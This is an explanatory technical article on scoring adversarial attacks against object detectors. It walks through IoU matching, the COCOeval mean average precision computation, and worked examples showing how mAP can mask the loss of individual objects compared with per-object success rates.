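# Per-object success rates and COCO mean average precision as measures of attacks on object detectors

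## What a detector reports and what an attack can change

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image and assigns each to a class such as "person" or "car". Self-driving cars, surveillance cameras and harvesting robots use detectors, and later parts of these systems act on what the detector reports. An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the image, or to the scene in front of the camera, that causes the detector to make errors.

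Researchers score attacks on object detectors in two main ways. One is a per-object success rate, the share of chosen objects on which the attack had its intended effect, such as the share of pedestrians that the detector no longer finds. The other compares the detector's overall precision on a whole annotated image collection with and without the attack. Researchers usually measure this as COCO mAP, the mean average precision on Common Objects in Context, a public dataset of everyday photographs with 80 object classes. The same attacks or detectors can rank differently under the two scores. Both scores start from the list of boxes a detector outputs for an image.

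### Boxes, classes and confidences

Each entry in that list consists of a rectangle around the supposed object (the bounding box), a class label, and a confidence score from 0 to 1 for that label, as Miller, Moghadam and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's in the Black Box?*. Most detectors choose from a fixed set of classes and treat everything else as background, though newer "open-vocabulary" detectors can take the class names as a text prompt. Detectors also calculate confidence in different ways. Early versions of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, multiply a score for the presence of any object by a score for the particular class. Boxes with a confidence of 0.6 are not necessarily right 60% of the time, and 0.6 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.6 from another.

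A detector starts with far more candidate regions than it should report. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, Miller and colleagues count 1,000 candidates in Faster R-CNN and 163,206 in RetinaNet, two detectors that appear in many older attack studies. Most are removed by a confidence threshold, because the detector drops every candidate that scores below it. In a deployed system this threshold is the operating point. If it is set at 0.30, a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.29 is dropped, and the braking system receives no detection to act on.

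Several candidates usually survive for the same object, and most detectors remove the spares by non-maximum suppression (NMS). The procedure runs separately for each class:

1. Sort the remaining boxes from the highest confidence to the lowest.
2. Keep the top box and delete every box that overlaps it heavily.
3. Move to the next box still on the list and repeat.

Three "car" boxes around one car, with confidences of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61, thus become a single box at 0.92.

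NMS sometimes deletes the wrong box. It relies on the best-placed box also having the highest confidence, and Miller and colleagues describe cases where a badly placed box with a higher score suppresses a well-placed one, so the detector misses an object it had located. NMS also treats each class separately, so an "oven" box and a "microwave" box can both survive on the same appliance. An attack may therefore add a wrong label without removing the right one, and anyone counting successes has to decide beforehand how to count such cases.

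Some recent detectors do not need NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector with two output branches. The default branch learns to give one box per object and reports at most 300 boxes per image, without NMS. The other produces dense, overlapping candidates, needs NMS, and is typically slightly more accurate. Some deployment software cannot run the default branch and automatically falls back to the dense one. The same trained model can therefore report different boxes for the same image, so an attack study should state which branch it tested.

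### Checking the boxes against ground truth

An evaluator checks a detector's output against ground truth, the boxes and class labels that annotators have assigned to the image. A reported box almost never matches an annotated one to the pixel, so the evaluator has to measure how closely they agree. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. It ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

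If an annotated box is 100 by 100 pixels and the reported box is the same size but shifted sideways by 20 pixels, the two boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000 pixels, so the IoU is 8,000 / 12,000, or about 0.67. A shift of one third of the width lowers the IoU to 0.5.

A matching rule determines when a reported box counts as finding an object. A common rule requires the right class, an IoU of at least 0.5, and a confidence at or above the operating point. The evaluator goes through the reported boxes from most to least confident, and each annotated object can match only once. A reported box that matches an object is a true positive (TP), and any other reported box is a false positive (FP), including a second box on an object that already has a match. An annotated object with no match is a false negative (FN).

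Suppose a street photograph has four annotated objects: two people, a car and a stop sign. With the operating point at 0.30, the detector reports five boxes.

| Reported class | Confidence | Object under the box | IoU | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| person | 0.95 | first person | 0.88 | true positive |
| car | 0.91 | car | 0.80 | true positive |
| person | 0.72 | second person | 0.63 | true positive |
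| stop sign | 0.66 | stop sign | 0.41 | false positive |
| person | 0.35 | a postbox | none | false positive |

The detector's box for the stop sign overlaps the sign too little to match it, so the box counts as a false positive and the unmatched sign counts as a false negative.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 3/5 or 0.60. Recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN), here 3/4 or 0.75. One minus recall is the miss rate, or false negative rate. Some studies combine precision and recall into the F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is 0.67 here. Counting true negatives is not useful because an image contains an unlimited number of places where a detector correctly reports nothing.

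All these figures depend on the operating point. Raising it to 0.80 leaves only the first person and the car, so precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.50, although the image and the detector are unchanged.

### What attacks do to the output

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST (2025)) classes these attacks as evasion, in which the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters its inputs. The altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. Detectors are harder to attack because, according to NIST, the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different scales. For example, if an attack lowers only the score of the strongest candidate box on a car, non-maximum suppression (NMS) no longer removes the runner-up, which takes its place. *Can Attack Difficulty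 Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026) adds that a detector predicts location, class and confidence jointly, so an attack can disturb several outputs and can partly succeed in several ways.

*Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) sorts attacks by their effect on the output, and most later work uses some version of this scheme. *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (Li and Shafto, 2024) gives good examples from COCO photographs.

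A vanishing attack makes the detector miss an object. In one of Li and Shafto's images, changing the pixels of a sandwich caused the detector YOLOv3 to miss a nearby bottle. A mislabelling attack leaves a box in place but gives it the wrong class. After a change to a sink, the detector SSD reported an oven as a microwave with a confidence of 0.96. A fabrication attack produces boxes where there is no object. An untargeted attack degrades the output without aiming at a particular object or error, so the resulting errors are mixed. In another of Li and Shafto's images, Faster R-CNN missed a kite and a baseball and reported bananas that were not there.

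On the street photograph, the counts would change as follows.

| Attack | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| vanishing: the car's box disappears | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| mislabelling: the car becomes a "boat" | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| fabrication: five boxes on empty road | 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

Recall is the same whether the detector misses the car or labels it a boat, and fabricating objects does not change it. Precision falls most under the fabrication attack, even though that attack hides no objects. The vanishing row would be the same if the attack had hidden a person instead of the car.

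Untargeted attacks can do any of this, and the outcome varies from picture to picture. Chow and colleagues ran four untargeted algorithms against the same Faster R-CNN detector. On a photograph of two cats, one algorithm made the detector return no boxes, while another left one cat correctly detected. On other photographs, the first algorithm produced false objects instead. Because an untargeted attack has no specific intended effect to check for, it is natural to score it by the overall damage.

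The word "targeted" causes some confusion. NIST calls an attack targeted when the attacker chooses which wrong class the model should output. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, extend this definition to vanishing attacks by treating the background as the chosen class. Chow and colleagues use the word in this broader sense, calling their vanishing attack targeted even though it tries to erase every object in the image. Li and Shafto's vanishing attack is aimed at one selected object. A count of lost objects therefore measures how thoroughly the attack cleared the image of objects for Chow and colleagues, and how often it removed the selected object for Li and Shafto.

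### Image-wide changes and patches

Attacks also differ in where they alter the image. *Suppress with a Patch* (2022) distinguishes small, imperceptible changes to pixels across the whole image from adversarial patches, which are visible noise concentrated in one region. An attacker can print a patch and put it in the scene, whereas image-wide changes require access to the image file or the camera feed. A limit on how much each pixel's value can change keeps image-wide changes hard to see. In the untargeted tests by Chow and colleagues, their own algorithm altered about 98% of pixels, none by more than roughly 3% of the range of possible values.

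*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors* (2026) adds attacks that restyle an object's entire surface, and argues that tiny pixel changes have limited practical effect because detectors resist them better than classifiers do. Their effect depends on what the attacker knows. With full knowledge of a YOLOv3 detector, Chow and colleagues cut its mean average precision on another benchmark, PASCAL VOC, from 83.43% to 0.56%. When they computed the changes on Faster R-CNN and tested the altered images on SSD300, mean average precision fell only from 76.11% to 75.80%.

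A patch can hide an object without touching it. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) demonstrated a patch that made YOLOv3 miss almost every object in the picture, including objects far from the patch. A patch laid over an object may hide it merely by covering it, so measuring an attack with the patch placed elsewhere rules out that explanation for missed detections.

The newer successors to these detectors are still vulnerable to attack. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested attacks on images that each contained one person. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the attacks succeeded in 73.1% of cases against YOLO11s, 56.7% against YOLO26s and 49.8% against RT-DETRv2, a transformer-based detector.

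### One object or a whole dataset

Li and Shafto's attacks disturb one object to make the detector fail on another. They did not use COCO mAP, the standard metric, because it measures precision over the whole dataset and they wanted to measure success on single objects. They counted an attack as successful when it disrupted the detection of the object they had selected.

A per-object success rate suits studies of attacks on particular objects. If an attacker wants one stop sign to disappear, it doesn't matter whether box quality declines elsewhere or the detector still finds every car. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), a study of detectors for radar images, notes that a fall in dataset-wide mAP combines vanished targets, false alarms and displaced boxes, and reports the false negative rate and the number of false positives per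 image alongside mAP. A handful of selected objects would be too narrow a basis for studies with broader questions, such as how much of a detector's general usefulness survives an attack.

The choice of measure can determine whether a safety evaluation reveals a fatal error. In a simulated drive towards a junction, with no attacker involved, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) found in *EPSM* that the F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 while the system missed the one vehicle about to collide with the car. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* that standard scores, including mAP, ignore how dangerous it is to miss a given object. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that the detector will find the object that is most dangerous to miss.

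## How COCO mean average precision is computed

COCO mAP scores a detector's output on a whole annotated dataset with one number from 0 to 1, which many papers report on a scale of 0 to 100. It is defined exactly by COCOeval, a short program that Piotr Dollár and Tsung-Yi Lin (2015) wrote for the COCO benchmark. Other toolkits copy or imitate it. The program matches detected boxes to annotated objects within each image, pools the results from all images into one ranking per class, and then averages the precision computed from these rankings.

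### Matching boxes within an image

COCOeval treats each combination of image and class separately. For the class "car" in one photograph, it compares the annotated cars only with the reported "car" boxes. If the detector labels a car as a boat, COCOeval counts a missed detection for "car" and a false positive for "boat".

For each image and class, the program matches boxes to objects in order of confidence, as in the street photograph, but it keeps at most the 100 most confident boxes. If a box reaches the IoU threshold with several unmatched objects, the program matches it to the one with the highest IoU. It does this matching separately at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

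*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) describes the assignment as greedy. Once the program has matched an object to a confident box, it does not reassign that object to a less confident box that fits better. Suppose a detector reports two boxes on the same car, the first with confidence 0.90 and IoU 0.57, the second with confidence 0.80 and IoU 0.92. At IoU thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55, the program matches the first box to the car and counts the second as a false positive. At thresholds from 0.60 to 0.90, the first box's IoU is too low, so the program counts it as a false positive and matches the second box to the car. At 0.95, both boxes are false positives and the car counts as missed.

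Sources disagree about whether the limit of 100 boxes per image applies to each class separately or to all classes together. The code applies it to each class, as does PyTorch's reimplementation, *ObjectDetectionAvgPrecisionRecall*. The COCO organisers' notes, reproduced on the web page *Metrics*, apply it across all classes. *Evaluating Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (2021) also describes a limit shared by all classes, which in effect forces a detector to rank its boxes for different classes against each other.

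The limit seldom matters on ordinary photographs, because COCO images contain 7.7 annotated objects on average. But if a fabrication attack produced 100 false "car" boxes with higher confidences than the real ones, the real boxes would fall outside the limit and the cars would count as missed, even though the detector still reported them. When all classes share one limit, false boxes of any class could have this effect.

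### Crowds and size ranges

COCOeval ignores some annotations, including "crowd" regions. According to *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014), when an image contained many objects of one class, such as people in a dense crowd or bananas on a truck, annotators outlined 10 to 15 individually and marked the rest as a single crowd region.

The program first tries to match each box to an ordinary object. If that fails, it compares the box with any crowd region of the same class. A box that matches a crowd region counts as neither a true nor a false positive. Any number of boxes can match the same crowd region.

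To compare a reported box with a crowd region, the program divides the shared area by the area of the reported box alone. The rule is explicit in a version of the code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and software. IoU would not work here, because a correct box of 50 by 100 pixels around one person, inside a crowd region of 800 by 200 pixels, has an IoU of only 5,000 / 160,000, or 0.03. The program's rule gives 1, so the program leaves the box out of the count. An attack that hides or fabricates a person inside a crowd region therefore does not lower the score.

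The same mechanism gives separate scores for small, medium and large objects, while the main score includes all sizes. COCO calls an object small if it covers less than 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels, and large if it covers more than 96 × 96 = 9,216. According to the notes in *Metrics*, about 41% of objects are small, 34% medium and 24% large. To compute AP for small objects, the program ignores all larger objects and the boxes that match them. It also ignores unmatched boxes whose area is outside the small range.

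### One ranking for the whole dataset

After matching, COCOeval takes one class and one IoU threshold at a time and sorts the boxes from all images into a single list by confidence. It then goes down the list and recalculates precision and recall after each box, measuring recall against all annotated objects of the class except the ignored ones. The values after the first k boxes are precision(k) and recall(k).

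Each k corresponds to a confidence threshold just low enough to include the first k boxes, so the list shows how precision and recall trade off as the threshold falls.

AP uses confidences only to rank boxes, so halving every confidence would leave it unchanged. The ranking includes boxes from all images, so a confident false box in one image lowers the precision at every less confident correct box in the others.

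For example, suppose three images contain four cars in total. The detector outputs four "car" boxes, three on cars and one on a postbox, so the fourth car has no box. With an IoU threshold of 0.50, the pooled list is as follows.

| Rank | Image | Confidence | Result | Precision | Recall | Adjusted precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.92 | true | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 2 | B | 0.81 | false | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
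| 3 | A | 0.64 | true | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | C | 0.30 | true | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Precision falls to 0.50 at the false box and then climbs again. Interpolation removes this dip, as the last column shows. The program works up from the bottom of the list and raises each precision to the highest value at that rank or any later one, so precision never increases as recall grows. The older PASCAL VOC benchmark also used this kind of interpolation, to reduce the impact of "wiggles" in the curve caused by small changes in the ranking (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*).

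COCOeval then reads the adjusted precision at 101 evenly spaced recall levels, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. At each level r it uses the first box in the list whose recall is at least r. If the detector never reaches that recall, the value is 0. In symbols:

p(r) = the highest precision(k) among all k with recall(k) ≥ r, or 0 if there is none

AP = [p(0) + p(0.01) + … + p(1)] / 101

In the example, precision is 1 at the 26 recall levels from 0 to 0.25, and it is 0.75 at the 50 levels from 0.26 to 0.75. It is 0 at the remaining 25 levels because the detector never finds the fourth car. AP is therefore (26 × 1 + 50 × 0.75 + 25 × 0) / 101 = 63.5 / 101, or about 0.63.

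### Averaging over overlap thresholds and classes

The value of 0.63 is the AP50 for cars, meaning AP at an IoU threshold of 0.50. COCO's main score averages AP over this threshold and nine higher ones, so it also depends on how closely the boxes fit the objects. Suppose the three correct boxes have IoUs of 0.93, 0.78 and 0.62, in order of confidence. As the threshold rises, each box becomes a false positive once the threshold exceeds its IoU.

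| IoU thresholds | Results down the list | AP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.55, 0.60 | true, false, true, true | 0.63 |
| 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 | true, false, true, false | 0.42 |
| 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 | true, false, false, false | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | false, false, false, false | 0.00 |

The average over the ten thresholds is 0.39. When a box's IoU falls below the threshold, the detector loses a true positive and gains a false positive.

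The last step is to average over classes. If C is the number of classes and AP(c, t) is the average precision for class c at IoU threshold t, then:

mAP = the sum of AP(c, t) over all classes and all ten thresholds, divided by 10 × C

With COCO's 80 classes, mean average precision is a plain average of 80 × 10 × 101 = 80,800 precision values. Every class has the same weight, however many objects it contains, so "toaster" counts as much as "person".

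COCOeval averages AP only over classes that have annotated objects in the test images. This hardly matters on the full COCO validation set, but many attack studies use a few hundred images or fewer. If none of those images contains a boat, a mislabelling attack that makes the detector label cars as boats lowers the AP for cars, but the false boat detections do not lower mAP any further. A fabrication attack that produced only false boat detections would leave mAP unchanged.

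The names of these scores vary. COCO's notes make no distinction between AP and mAP, and the main score is called AP there. Ultralytics, the company that develops YOLO26, calls the main score mAP50-95 and the score at an IoU of 0.50 mAP50. Its software uses the same column headings in the rows for single classes, which show the AP of that class. Without an IoU range, "mAP" in an attack paper may refer to either score, and the two scores in the car example are 0.63 and 0.39.

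### The PASCAL VOC measure and the reasons for the design

Much of the method comes from PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes whose annual competition ended in 2012. A box counted as correct in that competition only if its IoU with an object was above 0.5.

The organisers asked for confidences so that they could rank the boxes. Everingham and colleagues explain that a ranking shows the trade-off between false positives and missed objects without requiring an arbitrary weight for each kind of error. This is sensible for a competition, because the organisers could not know whether a detector would end up in a photo search engine, where a false box is a nuisance, or in a car, where a missed pedestrian may be fatal. Ranking also avoids comparing the raw confidences of different detectors. By contrast, someone who attacks a deployed system faces a detector that already has an operating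 point.

COCO kept the ranking but changed the overlap rule, averaging over ten IoU thresholds. *Metrics* calls this a break from tradition that rewards detectors with better localisation. At the usual single threshold of 0.50, a box that barely qualifies counts as much as a perfect one. In the car example, suppose an attack shifts the three correct boxes to an IoU of 0.58 each. AP50 stays at 0.63 because all three still match, but the average over ten thresholds falls from 0.39 to 0.13. COCO mAP can therefore fall sharply even when an attack hides no objects.

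The two benchmarks also sample the precision-recall curve differently. Until 2009, PASCAL VOC measured precision at 11 recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. From 2010 it used every point on the curve. For the car example at an IoU of 0.50, average precision is 0.61 with 11 levels, 0.625 with the exact area under the adjusted curve, and 0.629 with COCO's 101 levels.

Everingham and colleagues write that sampling at 11 recall levels was too crude to separate methods with low AP. Detectors under a strong attack often have low AP. Suppose one attack leaves a detector finding 1% of the objects in a class and another leaves it finding 9%, both with no false positives. With 11 recall levels, the detector scores 1/11, or 0.09, under both attacks, because it reaches only the level at 0. With COCO's 101 levels, it scores 0.02 under the first attack and 0.10 under the second.

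AP50 is often called the PASCAL VOC metric, but an AP50 on COCO is not comparable to a score on PASCAL VOC because the images also differ. Lin and colleagues tested a detector trained on PASCAL VOC on both datasets. It averaged 29.6 on PASCAL VOC 2012 and 16.9 on COCO, where scenes are more cluttered and more objects are partly hidden. A 20-point drop is therefore a different result on each dataset, and this detector could not drop that far on COCO because it started at 16.9.

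### Differences between implementations

Some programs report COCO mAP without using COCOeval. Ultralytics' software computes its own version and can also run a separate COCO-style evaluation. For YOLO26n, the smallest YOLO26 model, the two scores differ by about half a point on COCO's validation images, according to Ultralytics' *YOLO Performance Metrics*. They differ because Ultralytics' own version matches boxes to objects differently, allows 300 boxes per image by default instead of 100, and uses YOLO-format annotations, which omit crowd regions. Ultralytics also changed how it samples the precision-recall curve in version 8.4.219, so the same model can score slightly differently after that update.

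A half-point difference is negligible when an attack halves mAP, but it matters when comparing two weak attacks, or two defences that differ by a point. Researchers can avoid the problem by scoring the clean and attacked images with the same version of the same program. Detectron2, a detection toolkit from Facebook, includes a faster unofficial evaluator whose results should be very close to the official ones, but its documentation still recommends the official code for papers.

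Detectron2 reports "not a number" for every metric if the detector returns no boxes for the entire test set. For a vanishing attack, this outcome is a complete success, and the correct mAP is 0. A script that skips missing values when averaging several runs would drop the attack's best result.

### Boxes far below the operating point

Tracing the whole precision-recall curve requires low-confidence boxes that a deployed detector would discard. YOLO26 normally keeps only boxes with a confidence above 0.25. Ultralytics explains that validation lowers this threshold to 0.001 so that the curve covers nearly every possible operating point.

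Most of these extra boxes are wrong. When Ultralytics counted YOLO26n's boxes on COCO in a confusion matrix, lowering the threshold from 0.25 to 0.001 reduced precision from 0.733 to 0.039. But mAP rose from 0.336 to 0.402.

This is because false boxes at the bottom of the ranking cannot lower the precision of the boxes above them, while an occasional correct box extends the curve to a higher recall. Suppose the detector in the car example reported another 95 false boxes with very low confidences, followed by one that found the fourth car. Precision at the end of the list would be 4/100, or 0.04. The last 25 recall levels would each contribute 0.04 instead of 0, and AP50 would rise from 0.629 to 0.639. The 95 false boxes would not lower mAP, but a driver-assistance system that acted on them would be useless.

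The threshold therefore has to be the same for clean and attacked images. If an evaluator tested YOLO26n with a threshold of 0.001 on clean images and 0.25 on attacked ones, mAP would fall by 0.066 even if the attack had no effect.

Even with matching thresholds, an object that a deployed detector misses can still count as detected in mAP. Suppose an attack lowers the confidence of a pedestrian's box from 0.90 to 0.05. With an operating point of 0.25, the deployed detector no longer reports the pedestrian. In the mAP calculation, the box is still a true positive but ranks lower, and how much AP falls depends on how many false "person" boxes from the rest of the dataset now rank above it.

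## Why mAP can hide the loss of one object

An attack that hides one pedestrian may barely change COCO mAP. The pedestrian is one of thousands of objects in the average, and a box whose confidence has fallen below the operating point still counts in the ranking. The size of the change depends on how many objects the class has, how many of them the attack affects, and how the confidences of the other boxes change.

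### How much one object weighs

Each correct box raises recall by 1/N, where N is the number of annotated objects in the class. If T is the number of objects the detector finds and p(i) is the adjusted precision at the i-th correct box, the area under the adjusted precision-recall curve is:

AP = [p(1) + p(2) + … + p(T)] / N

In the earlier example with four cars, the adjusted precisions at the three correct boxes are 1.00, 0.75 and 0.75, so AP is 2.50 / 4, or 0.625. Suppose an attack deletes the second correct box, which has a confidence of 0.64. The remaining precisions are 1.00 and 0.67, so AP is 1.67 / 4, or 0.417. AP falls by 0.208 because the sum no longer includes the deleted box's 0.75, and because the precision at the next correct box drops from 0.75 to 0.67 now that there is one fewer correct box above it.

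The loss depends on where the deleted box ranked, but it is usually on the order of 1/N. COCO mAP averages over 80 classes, which reduces the loss to roughly 1/(80N). This assumes that the box was a true positive at all ten IoU thresholds. If the box fit loosely and was a true positive at only three, the loss is about three tenths as large.

The classes in COCO's 2017 validation set contain very different numbers of objects. Its 5,000 images contain 10,777 people, 75 stop signs and 9 toasters, excluding crowd regions. The table gives the approximate drop in mAP, on a scale of 0 to 100, when one object is lost.

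| Class | Annotated objects | Fall in the AP of the class | Fall in COCO mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| person | 10,777 | 0.009 | 0.0001 |
| stop sign | 75 | 1.3 | 0.02 |
| toaster | 9 | 11 | 0.14 |

Losing one toaster therefore lowers mAP about 1,200 times as much as losing one person. Papers usually report mAP to one decimal place, and the detector would have to lose about 860 people before mAP fell by 0.1. An attack that hid every person in the dataset and changed nothing else could lower mAP by at most 100/80, or 1.25, points.

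The figures for people are averages over many possible losses. COCOeval samples precision at 101 recall levels, which are about 108 people apart in a class of 10,777 people. If the detector loses one person, it usually still reaches the same highest recall level, so AP hardly changes. Occasionally it no longer reaches that level, and the AP for people can then drop by up to 1/101, or about one point.

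### One target per image

Many studies attack one object in each image. Li and Shafto, for example, picked one target at random from the objects the detector had correctly found in a COCO photograph. COCO's validation images contain about seven objects each. If the detector had found all seven and an attack hides its target in 60% of images, the attack removes 0.6 / 7, or about 8.6%, of the true positives.

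Suppose the detector starts with an mAP of 40 and the losses are spread evenly over classes and confidences. Then mAP falls to about 40 × (1 − 0.086), or 36.6. The real figure would be perhaps a point lower, because the false positives remain and precision drops slightly. If the detector had found fewer objects to begin with, say five per image, the same attack would remove 12% of the true positives and mAP would fall to about 35.2.

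In general, if an attack succeeds on a share s of its targets, with one target among n detected objects per image, then:

mAP after the attack ≈ mAP before × (1 − s/n)

With seven objects per image, even a perfect attack leaves an mAP of about 34.3, less than six points below the mAP after a useless attack. Raising the success rate from 60% to 70% lowers mAP by only 0.6 points, and two evaluation programs can differ by nearly that much on the same model.

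The estimate also assumes that the attack doesn't affect how well the detector finds other objects, which is often untrue. Li and Shafto's attacks altered a second object, and the detector could easily miss that one too. In such a test, mAP would combine the loss of the target with damage to detection of the second object and other objects in the image, so we could not tell from a four-point fall how often the detector had missed the target.

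Researchers can reduce the dilution by scoring the attacked class separately. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), which tests detectors that find drone transmissions in images of radio signals, reports AP for the target class and a separate mAP for all other classes. Separate scoring removes the factor of 80 but leaves the factor of N, unless the attack covers every object in the class.

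When an attack targets every object in a class, AP and success rates usually agree. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put a patch on every detected person in their test images. They trained patches with their method and an earlier one on each of eight detectors, then tested the patches on all eight. In 60 of the 64 combinations of training and test detector, mAP and the share of people lost ranked the two methods' patches in the same order.

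The exceptions were mostly small. The largest difference in mAP came from patches trained on YOLOv4-tiny and tested on YOLOv3. The older patch looked stronger by 5.5 points of mAP, although the success rates were nearly identical, at 55.97% and 55.99%.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) benchmarks defences against patches that hide pedestrians, and scores AP for people alone. Without a defence, this AP averaged 30.7 over 11 detectors. The defence NutNet raised it to 76.5, the highest average, and also left attackers with the lowest success rate. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the AP of the attacked class is a good guide to how well a defence works, and a better one than the defence's accuracy in locating patches. Their result supports using AP for one attacked class, a much narrower measure than mAP over 80 classes.

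*A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* avoids this problem because each of its photographs shows only one person. It compared detectors with vision-language models, which take an image and a text request and return a box, and it reported success rates. The vision-language models give no confidence score with the box, and AP needs those scores to rank detections.

### Lower confidences in the same order

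AP can fail to reflect the damage even when an attack affects every object and there is no dilution. AP uses confidences only to rank boxes, so it stays exactly the same if an attack changes the confidences but preserves their order within each class and leaves the boxes unchanged.

Suppose an attack multiplies every confidence by 0.4. A box at 0.95 drops to 0.38, and no box can score above 0.40. A detector with a confidence threshold of 0.50 now reports nothing, so its miss rate is 100%, but its mAP is unchanged.

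The argument holds only if all confidences fall together. If the attack affects only some images, the boxes in those images drop below false positives in the unattacked images, and AP falls. The table shows the effect of multiplying the confidences of the four "car" boxes from the earlier example by 0.4, first in image A alone and then in all three images.

| Images attacked | Boxes in order of confidence | AP50 | Cars found at 0.50 |
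|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.92 true, 0.81 false, 0.64 true, 0.30 true | 0.63 | 2 of 4 |
| A | 0.81 false, 0.37 true, 0.30 true, 0.26 true | 0.56 | 0 of 4 |
| A, B and C | 0.37 true, 0.32 false, 0.26 true, 0.12 true | 0.63 | 0 of 4 |

Both attacks make the deployed detector miss every car it had been finding. AP50 falls by 0.07 when the attack affects one image but is unchanged when it affects all three.

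Real attacks seldom scale every confidence by the same factor. A patch on a pedestrian mainly lowers the confidence of that pedestrian's box, while the confidences of false boxes elsewhere in the scene stay the same. Even so, if a detector produces few false "person" boxes above 0.10, the pedestrian's confidence can drop from 0.90 to 0.10 with little effect on AP.

The invariance also fails when boxes fall below the evaluation's confidence floor. With the usual floor of 0.001, multiplying confidences by 0.4 removes only boxes that started below 0.0025, which contribute little to AP. The study of drone detectors used a fixed confidence threshold of 0.4, where the same factor would remove practically every box and reduce AP to zero. An attack paper that reports AP therefore also needs to state the floor.

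Bad weather can have a similar effect without any attacker. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, note that AP and mAP combine results over many confidence thresholds, so they do not show the miss rate at the threshold in use. They chose a threshold for the detector YOLOv8x that kept misses to 20% on clear days. At night, the same threshold missed 28% to 36% of objects. Lower thresholds brought misses back to 20%, so many of the missed objects still had low-confidence boxes. Recovering them came with between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

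*ARMOR* (2026), a study of defences for detectors that find cars in aerial images, measures attack success mainly by the average confidence over all annotated cars. It adds AP to show how well the detector separates cars from everything else. Average confidence would reflect a uniform fall in confidence that AP misses, but it does not show how many cars were lost. If half the cars are at 0.9 and half at 0.1, the average is 0.5, the same as if every car were at 0.5. With an operating point of 0.4, the detector loses half the cars in the first case and none in the second.

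### Why mAP on a single image says little

Some papers print an mAP beside an example image to show what an attack did. The rest of the dataset doesn't dilute this score, but the score depends heavily on what else is in the image.

The street photograph from the first section has two people, a car and a stop sign, so its single-image score covers three classes. At an IoU of 0.50, AP is 1 for people, 1 for cars and 0 for stop signs, because the box on the sign fits too loosely, and the average is 0.67. The table shows the average after each of three attacks, with an operating point of 0.30.

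| Attack | AP50 averaged over the three classes | Objects lost at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.67 | none |
| the car's box disappears | 0.33 | the car |
| the second person's box disappears | 0.50 | one person |
| the car's confidence falls from 0.91 to 0.05 | 0.67 | the car |

Hiding the car lowers mAP twice as much as hiding one person, only because the photograph contains one car and two people. Lowering the car's confidence to 0.05 does not change mAP, because the image has no other "car" box to outrank it. In a ranking pooled across photographs, false "car" boxes from other images could move above it, so the average of many single-image scores differs from the mAP of the whole dataset.

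Single-image scores can also exaggerate an attack. Cao and colleagues show patched photographs in which mAP fell almost to zero even though the detector still placed boxes on every person. In some, it drew several overlapping boxes on one person, none with an IoU above 0.5. In others, it drew one box around only part of the body. A car that received these boxes would probably still brake. The matching rule causes this exaggeration, so a success rate that requires an IoU of 0.5 would have the same problem.

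### The REAP traffic-sign benchmark

An older benchmark, *REAP*, shows how far mAP and miss rates can diverge on real photographs. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) built it to test patches on road signs at a larger scale than physical experiments allowed. They labelled 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from a public dataset, Mapillary Vistas. For each sign they estimated the viewing angle and the lighting, so that a program could draw a patch onto it as it would appear in a photograph. To choose the drawing method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the results.

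The main version of the benchmark, added in a 2023 revision, has 100 sign classes. A simpler version, REAP-S, groups the signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The careful drawing greatly lowered the measured success rate. On REAP-S, a 10-by-10-inch patch succeeded against 39.2% of the signs that Faster R-CNN had found, compared with 73.1% when Hingun and colleagues instead pasted artificial signs onto background photographs.

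The attacker in these tests has full knowledge of the detector and makes one patch per sign class, using five reserved images. The patch is meant to make the detector miss or misclassify the sign. Hingun and colleagues report the miss rate at a single confidence threshold, the one with the best F1 score on unattacked images. According to the main text, they chose it on the validation set of a second sign dataset, but according to the appendix, they used clean REAP images and set a threshold for each detector and class.

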